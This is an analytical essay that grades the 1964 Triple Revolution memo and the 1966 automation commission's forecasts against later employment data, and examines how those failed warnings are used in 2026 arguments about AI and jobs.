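The commission started from a rule that holds whichever side is right. Output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force together just to keep unemployment steady. Shorter hours lower the requirement, because they spread the same work over more people. So unemployment falls only if

growth of output > growth of productivity + growth of the labour force − yearly fall in hours worked.

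Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Including government employees lowers the figure to 2.8 percent, for statistical reasons. Average hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. The labour force grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, and the table extends that rate to 1965.

| Percent a year | 1953–60 | 1960–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth (postwar trend) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
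| Labour force growth | 1.5 | 1.5 (assumed) |
| Fall in hours | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Output growth needed to hold unemployment steady | 3.9–4.0 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Actual output growth | 2.4 | slightly over 4.5 |
| Unemployment rate | rose from 2.9 to 5.6 | fell from 5.6 to 4.1 |

The trend rates give the right direction for the change in unemployment in both periods, but the wrong size. Output growth in the 1950s fell about 1.5 percentage points a year short of what the trend rates require, yet the commission wrote that an extra 0.4 points a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment. According to a footnote, the figures differ because the commission assumed that productivity would have grown no faster than it did in those years.

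The unemployment figures confirm the 0.4-point annual shortfall in output growth. Unemployment rose by 2.7 points in seven years, or about 0.4 points a year, and under the rule output growth fell short by roughly the same amount. This implies that output per hour grew by only 1.6 or 1.7 percent a year. If it had grown by 2.8 percent, unemployment would have passed 13 percent by 1960.

The footnote's assumption is flawed because productivity depends partly on demand. Firms tend to keep experienced workers through a slump, so output per hour grows slowly while sales are weak and catches up when sales recover. With stronger demand in the 1950s, productivity would probably have grown faster too, and 0.4 points would not have been enough. The commission conceded in general terms that a change in one of these quantities might change the others. Its argument still holds, because even 4 percent growth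 would have been well below the 5.2 percent the country achieved between 1947 and 1953.

The same effect ran in reverse after 1960. At the trend rates, unemployment should have fallen by at least 2.5 percentage points in five years, but it fell by 1.5, which suggests that productivity was growing faster than its trend. Output per hour normally grows fast during a recovery from a recession, as it did from 1961 to 1963, but the Triple Revolution committee had taken the fast growth of those years as the start of a new era.

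The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year as the large generation born after the war started work. Output would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising, but the American economy had "seldom, if ever" grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

This is close to the memo's own calculation. In April 1965, at hearings published as the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), Representative James O'Hara recalled his shock at an official estimate from the year before that output would have to rise by $30 to $35 billion in 1964 just to hold unemployment steady. The Triple Revolution committee had concluded from a similar figure that the task was becoming unmanageable. The commission thought that tax cuts and public spending could manage it. Its main evidence was the five years since 1960, a short record to support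 a promise about a whole decade.

### The back of the queue

The commission explained the high unemployment of less educated workers without relying on machines. It pictured the labour force as a queue, with the workers employers most wanted at the front. Employers hire from the front until they have enough people, so total demand decides how far down the queue they go. Schooling, age and racial prejudice affect a person's place in it. As more Americans finished high school, those who had not fell further back, even if their jobs had not changed.

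If this is right, extra demand should most help the people at the back of the hiring line. In 1965, the year after the tax cut, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The least educated gained most, although Killingsworth had thought it unlikely that a rise in demand would create many more jobs for low-skilled than for high-skilled workers. By the end of the year, the overall rate was down to 4.1 percent.

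Killingsworth never accepted this as proof. He estimated that the Vietnam War had lowered the unemployment rate by 0.9 points by 1969, because it took young men out of the civilian labour force and kept others in college. He attributed another 0.5 points to a 1965 decision to count people on certain government work programmes as employed and to the growth of those programmes, and 0.2 points to further changes of definition in 1967. Without these effects, he calculated, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.9 percent, rather than the 3.3 percent it reached in early 1969.

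These are serious corrections, but they apply to 1969, and the 1967 changes cannot have affected the numbers the commission used. He also objected that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. But defence orders are a form of spending, so this fits the demand explanation rather well. It does suggest that what the government buys matters, because weapons factories hired the kind of worker a general tax cut might have missed. His most awkward finding for the commission is that employment of less educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, during a boom.

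Unemployment rose again in the 1970s, and by July 1978 the new chairman of the same Council of Economic Advisers was calling for policies aimed at specific structural problems. The commission was probably right about the main cause of unemployment between 1953 and 1965, but that doesn't mean its explanation holds for every later period.

### How fast was technology changing?

The commission disagreed both with the view that the United States was close to "a glut of productivity" that would make paid work obsolete and with the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. It found that technological change had sped up in recent decades and might speed up further, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next ten years. The members wrote that they did not know whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone.

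The commission relied mostly on output per hour. In the private economy it had grown by 2 percent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 percent afterwards. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Without agriculture, the rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent, and the earlier period included the Depression. Still, output per hour doubles in 24 years at 3 percent growth, compared with 36 years at 2 percent. The commission thought this difference was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing.

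Output per hour only measures changes that have already happened, so to look ahead the commission used studies of how long inventions take to reach the market and spread. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations. Before the First World War, it typically took about 30 years for a technical discovery's commercial value to be recognized, and another 7 for a product to go on sale. After the Second World War, the two steps took 9 and 5 years. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and estimated that it took about 14 years from invention to first use, then between 1 and 15 more before half the firms in the industry had adopted the innovation. He found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than before.

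The commission concluded that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps 5 more to have a large effect on the economy. It reasoned that any technology that would matter much by 1975 should already be in commercial development, where people could identify it. Bell had gone further in his 1965 letter, saying that no technology still unknown was likely to be important before 1985.

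This argument is useful because it limits how far unforeseen developments can make a ten-year forecast wrong, but it rests on a few dozen cases. Lynn's 20 innovations covered three periods, so each average came from a handful, and the commission acknowledged that so few case studies could not be conclusive. The argument also gives little reassurance about machines already on the market, as computers were in 1966. Bell had some evidence on these from ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees. Their new data-processing machines displaced only 1,600 people over three years, of whom 2 percent lost their jobs. He thought this was because the government's demand for staff had stayed steady, so the finding might not apply to a shrinking industry.

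The commission admitted that displacement elsewhere was much larger. Farm output rose 1.4 percent a year after the war while farm productivity rose 5.7 percent, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of them, the members wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year.

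The government's Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964, with about as many jobs for unskilled labourers as before. The projection assumed that unemployment would be 3 percent and that the government would keep demand growing, so it could not test whether technology would cause mass unemployment. The Bureau also warned that if non-white workers kept only their existing share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate.

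### Public jobs and an income floor

The commission matched its remedies to workers' places in the queue for jobs. Tax and spending policy would first help those at the front, and the members wanted it to bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967. Training would help people further back. The commission recommended that the government act as an employer of last resort for those whom employers still passed over, paying at least the federal minimum wage for useful work in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It estimated that such services could use 5.3 million more people, and proposed to start with about 500,000 jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. The Triple Revolution committee had asked for a similar sum for public works but expected it to achieve much less.

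The commission wanted a minimum family income for people who could not or should not work. Existing welfare payments reached less than a quarter of the 35 million poor, and typically fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax like the one Milton Friedman had proposed, which would reduce a family's payment by only part of what the family earned. Estimates of the cost ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

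The Triple Revolution committee wanted a guaranteed income because it expected jobs to run out. The commission supported an income floor because it judged the country rich enough to afford one, and it thought nearly everyone should, and wanted to, earn a living. Their agreement on the remedy therefore does little to support the memo's forecast. The commission also recommended fourteen years of free schooling, help for workers who had to move, and a national computer system to match people with vacancies. In 2014 the economics blog Conversable Economist remarked that the commission's description of the problem sounded quite modern, while its policies had come to seem fairly extreme.

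### The reservations

All the members signed the report, but two groups attached comments with opposing criticisms. Reuther and the other union leaders, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". They agreed, however, that the problems of the coming decade were economically solvable, and said the obstacles were political. Philip Sporn of the American Electric Power Company, joined by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, thought the report gave technology too little credit. He described automation as the continuation of 200 years of progress. Neither group disputed the finding that enough demand could offset technological change.

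The members disagreed more about the role of government. The union leaders, Bell and Young wanted voluntary national economic planning. Sporn opposed even a permanent body of private citizens to discuss national goals, which he thought contrary to a free society. President Johnson had specifically asked the commission to consider working hours, one of the quantities in its own rule. The members debated the question at length, failed to agree, and decided unanimously not to publish their differences.

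Leontief thought the search for consensus had kept the commission from asking the hardest questions, such as how to stop extra government spending from simply raising wages and prices. The commission discussed inflation mainly as a reason for more training and did not explain how wages and prices would stay in check as unemployment fell.

Leontief made his larger objection with a fable about horses. The United States had more than 20 million of them in 1910, after a long period of growth. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would have projected that growth to continue and recommended enough spending to keep every horse busy. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them, and no budget deficit could have saved the horses' jobs. Leontief did not expect a democracy to let this happen to people. But he thought the real question was how workers and the owners of machines would divide the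 national income, so he singled out the negative income tax as the commission's most notable idea.

In his 1965 letter, Bell gave the standard reply, using an example from the economist Herbert Simon. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms will then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, because people keep the work in which the machine's advantage is smallest. This is a good reason to expect that some work will always be left for people, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts in 1930, but the work was often worth less than the cost of keeping the horse. The commission looked no further than 1975, so it did not have to consider whether human wages could ever fall below the cost of living.

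## How wrong were the warnings of the 1960s?

Almost every prediction in the Triple Revolution memo about the next ten years was false. The commission that rejected the memo in 1966 judged the pace of technology well but wrongly assumed that the government could keep unemployment low, as the 1970s showed. The memo was most accurate about particular groups, such as factory workers, miners and men who stopped looking for jobs.

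### The memo, claim by claim

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution gave no target years, so anyone grading its memo has to decide what "in coming years" means. The verdicts below allow about ten years, except where the committee clearly meant longer. The data on outcomes come mostly from official American statistics. The figures for Black unemployment cover all non-white workers, because the government published no separate series for Black workers until the 1970s.

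| Claim | Date implied | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour will rise faster than before | From 1964 on | Growth since the 1960s has generally been 2 percent a year or less | False |
| Creating enough demand will get harder | Each year | Unemployment fell from 5.0 percent in August 1964 to 3.4 percent in early 1969, then drifted up in the 1970s | False in the 1960s |
| Private employers have almost stopped creating jobs outside services | Already true in 1964 | Factories added 4 million jobs between 1961 and 1969 | False |
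| No significant private job creation, if computers work especially well in services | "Coming years" | Private payrolls grew from about 49 million in 1964 to 58 million in 1969 | False, though the condition was not met |
| Black unemployment will not drop substantially | None | 9.8 percent in 1964, 6.4 in 1969, about 14 in 1975 | False within five years |
| More and more people are giving up on work for good | Already under way | Participation rose sharply among women and slipped among men | False overall, partly right for men |
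| A permanent class of poor and jobless people is forming | Already under way | Poverty fell from 19 percent in 1964 to 12 percent in 1969, and has mostly stayed between 11 and 15 percent since | Mostly false |
| Unemployment would be several times higher if military and space spending stopped absorbing 10 percent of output | Whenever spending falls | Defence took about 3 percent of output in 2000, when unemployment was 4 percent | False |
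| Events will force far more radical public measures | "Very near future" | Congress never passed a general income guarantee | False |
| Unprecedented economic and social disorder, unless the country adopts such policies | None | Riots in many cities between 1965 and 1968, during an economic boom | Mostly false |
| Most people will have no conventional job | Before about 2040 to 2080 | Most working-age adults still have one | Not yet due |

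The claim about private jobs failed fastest. When the committee wrote the memo, factories were three years into a long expansion in which their employment grew by 27 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The committee's figures stopped in 1962 and missed most of that expansion. The condition about services makes the forecast logically defensible, but the committee had used the forecast to persuade a president that jobs were disappearing.

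Growth in output per hour did not speed up either. Steven Lagerfeld, writing in The American Interest, notes that in manufacturing, where machines are easiest to install, output per hour kept growing at close to 3 percent a year. Factory output rose quickly while factories' share of all jobs shrank. The committee's forecast fits manufacturing fairly well, but the committee wrongly expected the rest of the economy to follow.

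Black unemployment fell by a third in five years, a substantial drop. It then rose to nearly 20 percent in 1983, and the annual rate did not return to its 1969 level until about 2018. One could therefore call the committee's prediction roughly right if it meant the next half-century. But the committee's explanation looks wrong. The Black rate stayed at around twice the white rate in good years and bad, so it moved with the whole economy. Steady displacement by machines would have pushed it up in good years too.

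The committee also believed that growing numbers of people were leaving the labour force for good. But the share of women in the labour force rose from 39.3 percent in 1965 to 51.0 percent in 1979, according to *New economic projections* (1981), an article from the Bureau. The men's share fell from 80.7 to 77.9 percent, but that includes students and men who retired early, so men aged 25 to 54 are a better test. About 97 percent of them were in the labour force in the mid-1960s, 94 percent in 1980 and about 89 percent in the early 2020s. This decline is real and lasting, and economists still argue about its causes, but it has taken sixty years and most of it came after 1980.

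The memo treated the poor and the jobless as nearly the same people. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress found that about half of the poor in 1963 lived in families whose breadwinner worked full-time, so their problem was low pay. The memo's description of poverty as persistent had some basis, since the rate has barely improved since the early 1970s, but job losses to machines explain at most part of that persistence.

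The committee had expected disappearing jobs to lead to social disorder. A sympathetic reader might count the riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965 and in Detroit in 1967 as that disorder, but they happened while unemployment was falling among Black workers as well as white workers.

### Why unemployment fell

Unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in May 1961 to 5.0 percent in August 1964 and 3.8 percent in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist. The first part of the fall was an ordinary recovery from recession, which stalled at about 5.5 percent. The committee took this stall for a permanent condition. Unemployment began to fall again in early 1964, when the tax cut took effect.

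The timing favours the commission's view that unemployment was high because people and firms were spending too little. The Vietnam War may also have reduced unemployment, since the United States was sending large numbers of troops there by the second half of 1965. But unemployment was already down to about 4.5 percent by the middle of that year, so the war can explain at most the last part of the fall before the commission reported. It explains much more of the later fall to 3.4 percent.

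Killingsworth calculated that the new government work programmes also lowered the official unemployment rate, but his figure is for 1969, when the programmes were much larger, so the effect must have been smaller in early 1966. The growth in total employment is harder to explain away, since it was 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, compared with an average of 1.1 million a year from 1960 to 1965.

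The committee can hardly claim that the government averted the harm it had predicted, since it dismissed Johnson's measures in advance and he never adopted the guaranteed income it proposed. The Council of Economic Advisers has a stronger claim to have averted a harm, because it warned in 1963 that unemployment would stay high without a tax cut, but nobody knows how the economy would have done if Congress had rejected the cut.

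War orders don't explain why the memo was wrong, although the committee's remarks about military spending would suggest that they do. After the war, defence spending fell to about 5 percent of national output in the late 1970s, yet unemployment was around 6 percent in 1978. "Several times" the 1964 rate would have meant 15 percent or more.

None of this proves that unemployment below 4 percent could last. Inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1965 to more than 5 percent in 1969. Killingsworth had expected prices to rise before unemployment reached 4 percent. He was too pessimistic about the number, but he was right that inflation would be a problem.

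### The commission's forecasts

The commission's forecasts are much easier to check than the memo's because they extended only to the mid-1970s and the Bureau of Labor Statistics supplied projections for 1975.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharp break in technical progress | Next ten years | Productivity growth did not accelerate, and it slowed after 1973 | Right |
| Technologies that will matter by 1975 are already in commercial development | 1975 | The microprocessor went on sale in 1971 but had little economic effect by 1975 | Right |
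| 88.7 million people employed, at 3 percent unemployment | 1975 | About 86 million employed, at 8.5 percent unemployment | Close on jobs, far off on unemployment |
| 19.7 million factory jobs | 1975 | About 18.3 million | Too high |
| About as much demand for less skilled workers as in 1964, or more | 1975 | Jobs for machine operators and labourers grew, but more slowly than projected | Roughly right |
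| Non-white unemployment about 2.5 times the average, if recent trends continue | 1975 | About 1.6 times | Too gloomy |
| Officials will not allow another period of slow growth in demand | To 1975 | Two recessions | Wrong |

The commission's best forecast was its technological one. The American Interest reports that it drew partly on a survey of the 36 largest industries, 16 of which seemed unlikely to see any automation within a decade. Such a survey could easily have missed something, since people who know an industry well don't always see what is coming from outside it. In this case they had enough time to see it, because computers spread slowly.

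The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that employment would grow by 33 percent between 1960 and 1975, and it actually grew by 31 percent, according to *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999), a review by a Bureau official. The projected level was 3.2 percent too high, a somewhat larger error than those growth rates imply, but still small for a forecast made a decade ahead.

The Bureau was lucky, however. Its 88.7 million jobs at 3 percent unemployment implied a labour force of about 91 million. The actual labour force was about 94 million, and 8 million of those people had no job. According to Fullerton's *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (1982), the Bureau had expected too many men and too few women in the labour force. The extra women nearly made up for the recession, so the number of jobs came out about right. Tschetter's *An evaluation of BLS'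 projections of 1980 industry employment* (1984) found that errors in the labour force and in unemployment also offset each other in the Bureau's next projections, for 1980.

We can therefore learn little from the projection for 1975 about whether an economy can always provide enough jobs. The labour force was 94 million, so 3 percent unemployment would have required about 91 million jobs, and the country was 5 million short of that. It was a bad recession year, but Tschetter reports that unemployment trended upwards through the 1970s and did not return to its 1973 level after the recession ended.

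The commission had written that if unemployment crept up again, public policy would be at fault, not technology. No unemployment figure could refute this, because any rise can be blamed on a government that should have done more. The committee's claim that a steady unemployment rate concealed growing numbers of people who had given up looking for work has a similar problem. But the commission was overconfident about policy. Daniel Bell, one of its members, said that full employment was "no problem" in a peacetime economy if the government was willing to use its powers over taxes and spending. In the 1970s governments faced high inflation and high unemployment together, and more spending would have made the inflation worse.

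The Bureau did better on the broad kinds of work than on particular occupations. Rosenthal's comparison for 1960 to 1975 includes these groups:

| Occupation group | Projected change, percent | Actual change, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 73 | 73 |
| Clerical | 51 | 57 |
| Service | 53 | 47 |
| Craft workers | 33 | 30 |
| Operators and labourers | 18 | 11 |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −38 | −43 |

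The two groups most exposed to machines, farm workers and factory operators, both did worse than the Bureau expected. Rosenthal could check 76 of the 162 projections for single occupations, and the Bureau got the direction right in 64. In 11 of the other 12, it expected growth and the occupation shrank. Most of these occupations had fewer than 50,000 workers, and the Bureau had expected only slight growth in about half of them. Still, the errors were mostly in the direction of too much growth, and Rosenthal saw the same pattern in the projections for 1984 to 1995, when the Bureau seemed reluctant to forecast that any occupation would decline. Official forecasters predicted totals much better than the committee did, but they tended to miss the displacement that worried the committee.

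### What RAND's experts expected

The signers of the memo were mostly writers and activists. A study from almost the same time by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the American military, helps show whether technical experts did any better. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of experts to predict developments up to fifty years ahead in six fields, including automation.

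The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts never meet. Each fills in a questionnaire alone, sees a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answers again. This is meant to stop persuasive speakers from swaying the others and to let people change their minds without embarrassment. The study ran for four rounds, about two months apart. It involved 82 people, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants, and each panel returned an average of only 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

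The automation panel expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25 percent of the workforce of the time. Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's forecasts by median date, the year by which half the experts thought the event more likely than not to have happened, and this one falls between a forecast for 1974 and another for 1979. Nearly all the panelists thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, and most thought the right measures could prevent severe disruption.

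The experts gave their highest ratings to creating new types of employment and retraining people who lost their jobs. They were lukewarm about cutting the working week by a fifth, and thought laws to protect household and service jobs from machines would do almost no good. Gordon and Helmer admitted they had not expected the experts to take the possibility of upheavals so seriously.

The forecast for offices was wrong by a wide margin. Clerical employment grew by 57 percent between 1960 and 1975, faster than the Bureau had projected. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that even the Bureau had badly underestimated the number of cashiers and bank tellers in its projections for 1980, at a time when people were talking about a coming "cashless society". The experts may still have been right about displacement even though clerical jobs grew, since machines could have taken over a great deal of office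 work while paperwork grew even faster. But a panel that foresaw the growth in paperwork would have had much less reason to worry about unemployment.

The panel's forecasts of what machines could do were often too early. They expected automatic translation to be in use by 1984, and machines that could understand a standard intelligence test and score above 150 by 2000. Computers can now do both, decades later than the panel thought. Other experts in the same study expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, so the optimism about technology went well beyond automation. Bell had used Herbert Simon's argument about bookkeepers and stenographers to reassure people, but The American Interest quotes Simon as predicting in 1956 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

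One reason such dates slip is that a machine can exist for years before many employers buy it. General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961, where it lifted red-hot door handles and dropped them into cooling liquid. The workers were glad to be rid of the task. But few American manufacturers bought one, because labour was plentiful and the robot was expensive and unproven, so for years it displaced hardly anyone.

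The Bureau's economists, who mostly extended past trends and adjusted them for known changes in technology, forecast office jobs much more accurately than the RAND experts did. This is some reason to trust trends over imagination, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Extending trends will always work well in a decade without a sharp break, and the question in 1964 was whether there would be one.

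### The losses that did happen

The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, says that in retrospect the fears of the early 1960s were unfounded. He is right about mass unemployment, but people in some places had already experienced something close to what the committee described.

Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. In early 1966, even after two good years, factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, gave both figures in his introduction to its report and called Appalachia, the mountainous coal region of the eastern United States, "evidence of our failure to cope". Machines were only part of the cause. Miners would have lost jobs even if mining methods had not improved, because railways were switching from coal to diesel and households to oil and gas.

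Agriculture is the clearest case of machines displacing workers, and it kept losing jobs after 1964, faster than the Bureau expected. Many of the people affected were Black. By Bowen's account, mechanical cotton pickers, combine harvesters and farm chemicals pushed Black families off the land and into the cities. They arrived when the economy was growing too slowly to hire everyone and machines were reducing the number of semiskilled and unskilled factory jobs they could have filled.

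This is the best case for the memo. Machines had helped to shut many Black workers out of farming and then out of factories, and the committee took their situation more seriously than most economists did. National figures cannot show how much of the later unemployment in the industrial cities came from machines rather than from discrimination, poor schools, recessions or factories moving away. But most of the losses had already happened, so the committee didn't need a forecast to make this point. Its mistake was to treat those losses as the start of something that would soon happen to everyone.

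### Did the debate stop too early?

Lagerfeld complains that the debate was over by the time automation began to take a heavy toll on industry, after the recession of 1973–74. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint. He thinks the greater failure came in the mid-1960s, when public attention shifted to the Vietnam War and civil rights, rather than with the early forecasts.

Factory employment does not fit this timing very well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing lost 1.5 million jobs in the first recession of the 1970s and 2 million in the second, but it regained them. Annual figures in FRED's *Employment in Manufacturing in the United States* show 21.1 million people working in manufacturing in 1973, 19.5 million in 1975 and 22.5 million in 1979. A count based on employers' payrolls gives lower totals but also peaks in 1979, at about 19.5 million jobs, or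 a quarter of all private employment (Handley 2024).

The lasting decline therefore began in 1979, just as people had begun to worry about the microchip. Lagerfeld's own article also dates the first absolute fall in factory jobs to the dot-com bust of 2000, which is hard to reconcile with heavy losses after 1973.

His argument is stronger if the toll means something other than the number of jobs. Manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs peaked at 32 percent in 1953 and was down to 8 percent in 2017. Middle-paid workers, whose wages lagged after the mid-1970s, had good reason to want a public debate. But manufacturing's share began falling before the scare of the 1960s and continued to fall through it, so the decline does not support the idea that the trouble started after everyone had stopped paying attention.

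How much of the decline was due to machines and how much to trade seems to depend on the period. The United States exported more goods than it imported until 1971, so imports cannot explain much of the falling share in the 1950s and 1960s. Rising factory productivity and people spending more of their income on services explain it better.

The warnings are harder to judge after 1979. According to RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018), factory employment fell by only 12 percent between 1979 and 2000. Payroll figures published by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, show that it then fell by a third in ten years, from 17.3 million jobs in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010.

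From 1979 to 2000 factory employment shrank by about half a percent a year. By the commission's rule about output and productivity, if output per worker was growing by 3 percent a year, output must have been growing by about 2.5 percent. From 2000 to 2010 employment shrank by about 4 percent a year. Machines alone could have caused that only if productivity growth had suddenly jumped. The more natural explanation is that sales by American factories stopped growing because of two recessions and a surge of imports, especially from China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

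The two causes cannot be fully separated, though. A firm that faces cheap imports may install robots to survive, and its workers then lose their jobs to both. Foreign competition also tends to close the plants that use the most labour, which raises average productivity even if nobody buys a new machine.

Lagerfeld criticises politicians for blaming Japan, and later China, for lost factory jobs when economists had evidence that automation was responsible. Elsewhere in the article he reports, without quite reconciling the two claims, that some economists attribute a majority of the losses to outsourcing and trade. If those economists are right, the politicians were more right than wrong, and a stronger warning about automation in 2000 would have prepared factory workers for the smaller of their two problems.

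## How have the failed warnings been used in later arguments?

People mostly bring up old automation scares to argue against worrying about a new one. They make three arguments, often in the same article. The first is that job scares have always failed, so the scare about AI and jobs will fail too. The second is that scares about technology in general have failed, so warnings of an AI catastrophe will as well. The third is that people give these warnings because the public has an appetite for stories of doom or because somebody makes money by telling them. A smaller group of writers uses the same history to argue for taking the new warnings seriously, because they think the warnings of the 1960s were early rather than wrong.

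### How the 1960s became a stock example

Economists use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the mistake they think the warners keep making, which is to believe that labour-saving machines reduce the total number of jobs. The name is a little unfair, because most Luddites had other complaints.

In 2013, when American unemployment was still above 7 percent after the Great Recession, the Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* retold the story of the 1960s scare. So did *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?* (Miller and Atkinson, 2013), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Miller and Atkinson described the 1955 hearings, President Kennedy's remark that automation was the main domestic challenge of the sixties, and the 1966 commission, which in their words found that technology "did not pose a threat to employment". They wrote that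 each time, employment recovered and the fear receded.

This is a fair summary of the commission's main finding, and Miller and Atkinson mention that the commission wanted stronger social protections. But they leave out that it also rejected the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. Their account of the decade also omits the Triple Revolution memo, so readers learn that people were afraid but not what anyone had predicted.

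Robert Atkinson returned to the subject with John Wu in ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), which used census data to measure what they call occupational churn. If the total number of jobs grows by 10 percent in a decade and one occupation grows by only 4 percent, that occupation has fallen 6 percentage points behind. They added up these gaps, above and below the average, and divided by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. Churn was 46 percent in the 1960s, 18 percent in the 2000s and 10 percent in the five years to 2015.

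This is a good reply to anyone who claimed in 2017 that technology was already disrupting work at a record pace. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the data stop seven years before ChatGPT. Atkinson and Wu wrote that predictions of human redundancy had always been overstated, but they quoted none from the 1960s. Their data are fairly favourable to the committee that issued the 1964 warning, which by their measure was living through the fastest reshuffling of occupations in a series that begins in 1950. Part of that peak may be an artefact, because material movers appear among both the decade's big losers and its fastest growers, which suggests that the census was classifying some workers differently.

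Five days after the study came out, a column in the Sun Journal (2017) said it debunked the notion that robots would lead to permanently high unemployment, although churn up to 2015 cannot show that. Like business-friendly writers, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), which campaigns for better pay, used the study. It cited Atkinson and Wu on slow productivity growth and called the robot scare a distraction from the policies that had held wages down.

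By 2026, most of the detail had disappeared from these arguments. When venture capitalists and think tanks claimed in essays that year that alarmists are always wrong, they usually did not cite the 1960s evidence.

### "Job scares have always failed"

The better versions of this argument explain why the scares failed. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026), David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls the fear of AI the lump-of-labour fallacy "with updated branding". He expects cheaper goods to lead to new work, as they have before. Farms employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent in 2017, as workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. He argues that anyone who expects a different result this time has to explain what has changed.

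Miller and Atkinson add that some kinds of work are hard to automate at any given time, and that machines spread slowly. The elevator operators in *False Alarmism* are an example of slow spread. Otis developed self-service elevators in the 1920s, but the United States still had 114,473 operators in 1950, and the occupation didn't disappear until about 1990.

Several free-market groups made similar cases in 2026. The R Street Institute recalled a 2016 bet in which the AI expert Ethan Mollick wagered that robots would take half of all warehouse jobs within ten years, leaving about 450,000. There are now about 1.8 million. In *Don't Panic*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) pointed to the car industry, which employed 175,000 Americans in 1917 and employs about a million today, despite a century of automation. The Cato Institute published Schlott (2026), *Artificial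 Intelligence Is Scary*, whose full title adds that history shows technology making lives better. Cato also republished Frazier and Chilson (2026), *Something Big Is Happening in AI*, a reply to a viral essay in which Matt Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic. Frazier and Chilson agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but denied that it is an epidemic people should wait out.

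The history in these pieces is usually right about total employment but weaker on who was hurt. George writes that farm workers "flowed" into new industries, without mentioning the urban poverty that the 1966 commission described. He also says that travel agents who lost their jobs to the internet found work elsewhere. His evidence is that about the same share of Americans have jobs as in 2000, after adjusting for ageing. This shows that the economy replaced the jobs, but not what happened to the agents. Agents who kept their jobs did well. Average pay at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average, though this could partly be because the lower-paid agents left first.

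In *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (2021), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues matched patents from 1850 to 2010 to the occupations whose tasks they resembled. They found that innovation was mostly associated with lower pay and employment for workers already in those occupations. This is compatible with rising employment overall, but "flowed" is a poor description of what many workers went through. The Center for Retirement Research's *Is This Time Different?* gives a more balanced summary, in which machines brought growth and new jobs but also painful short-term transitions for displaced workers.

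Some of the optimists still support help for people who lose their jobs. George expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. Atkinson and Wu wanted better temporary income support, and wanted states to let unemployed people train without losing their benefits. But ITIF rejected a universal basic income, arguing that it would encourage people not to work, whereas the commission had recommended public jobs and an income floor. Later writers tend to accept the commission's diagnosis but leave out its more expensive recommendations.

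Higgins chose an industry that suits his argument. By his own figures, car makers employ about as many people as they did in 1979, while manufacturing as a whole has lost about 7 million jobs. He acknowledges this and points out that service jobs grew by about 10 million in the 1980s alone, but a steelworker would draw a different lesson from the same decades.

Some of the smaller factual claims are simply wrong or misleading:

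- Miller and Atkinson wrote that unemployment had fallen to "new record lows" by 1966. It had been about a point lower in 1953.
- The Wilson Quarterly reported that the wait between an innovation and a commercial product had fallen from 30 years to nine. That counts only the first of the two steps in Frank Lynn's figures, which makes the fall look steeper than it was.
- George denies that spreadsheets doomed the bookkeepers and describes an "explosion" of them. A few lines later he counts about a million fewer bookkeepers and 1.5 million more financial analysts.
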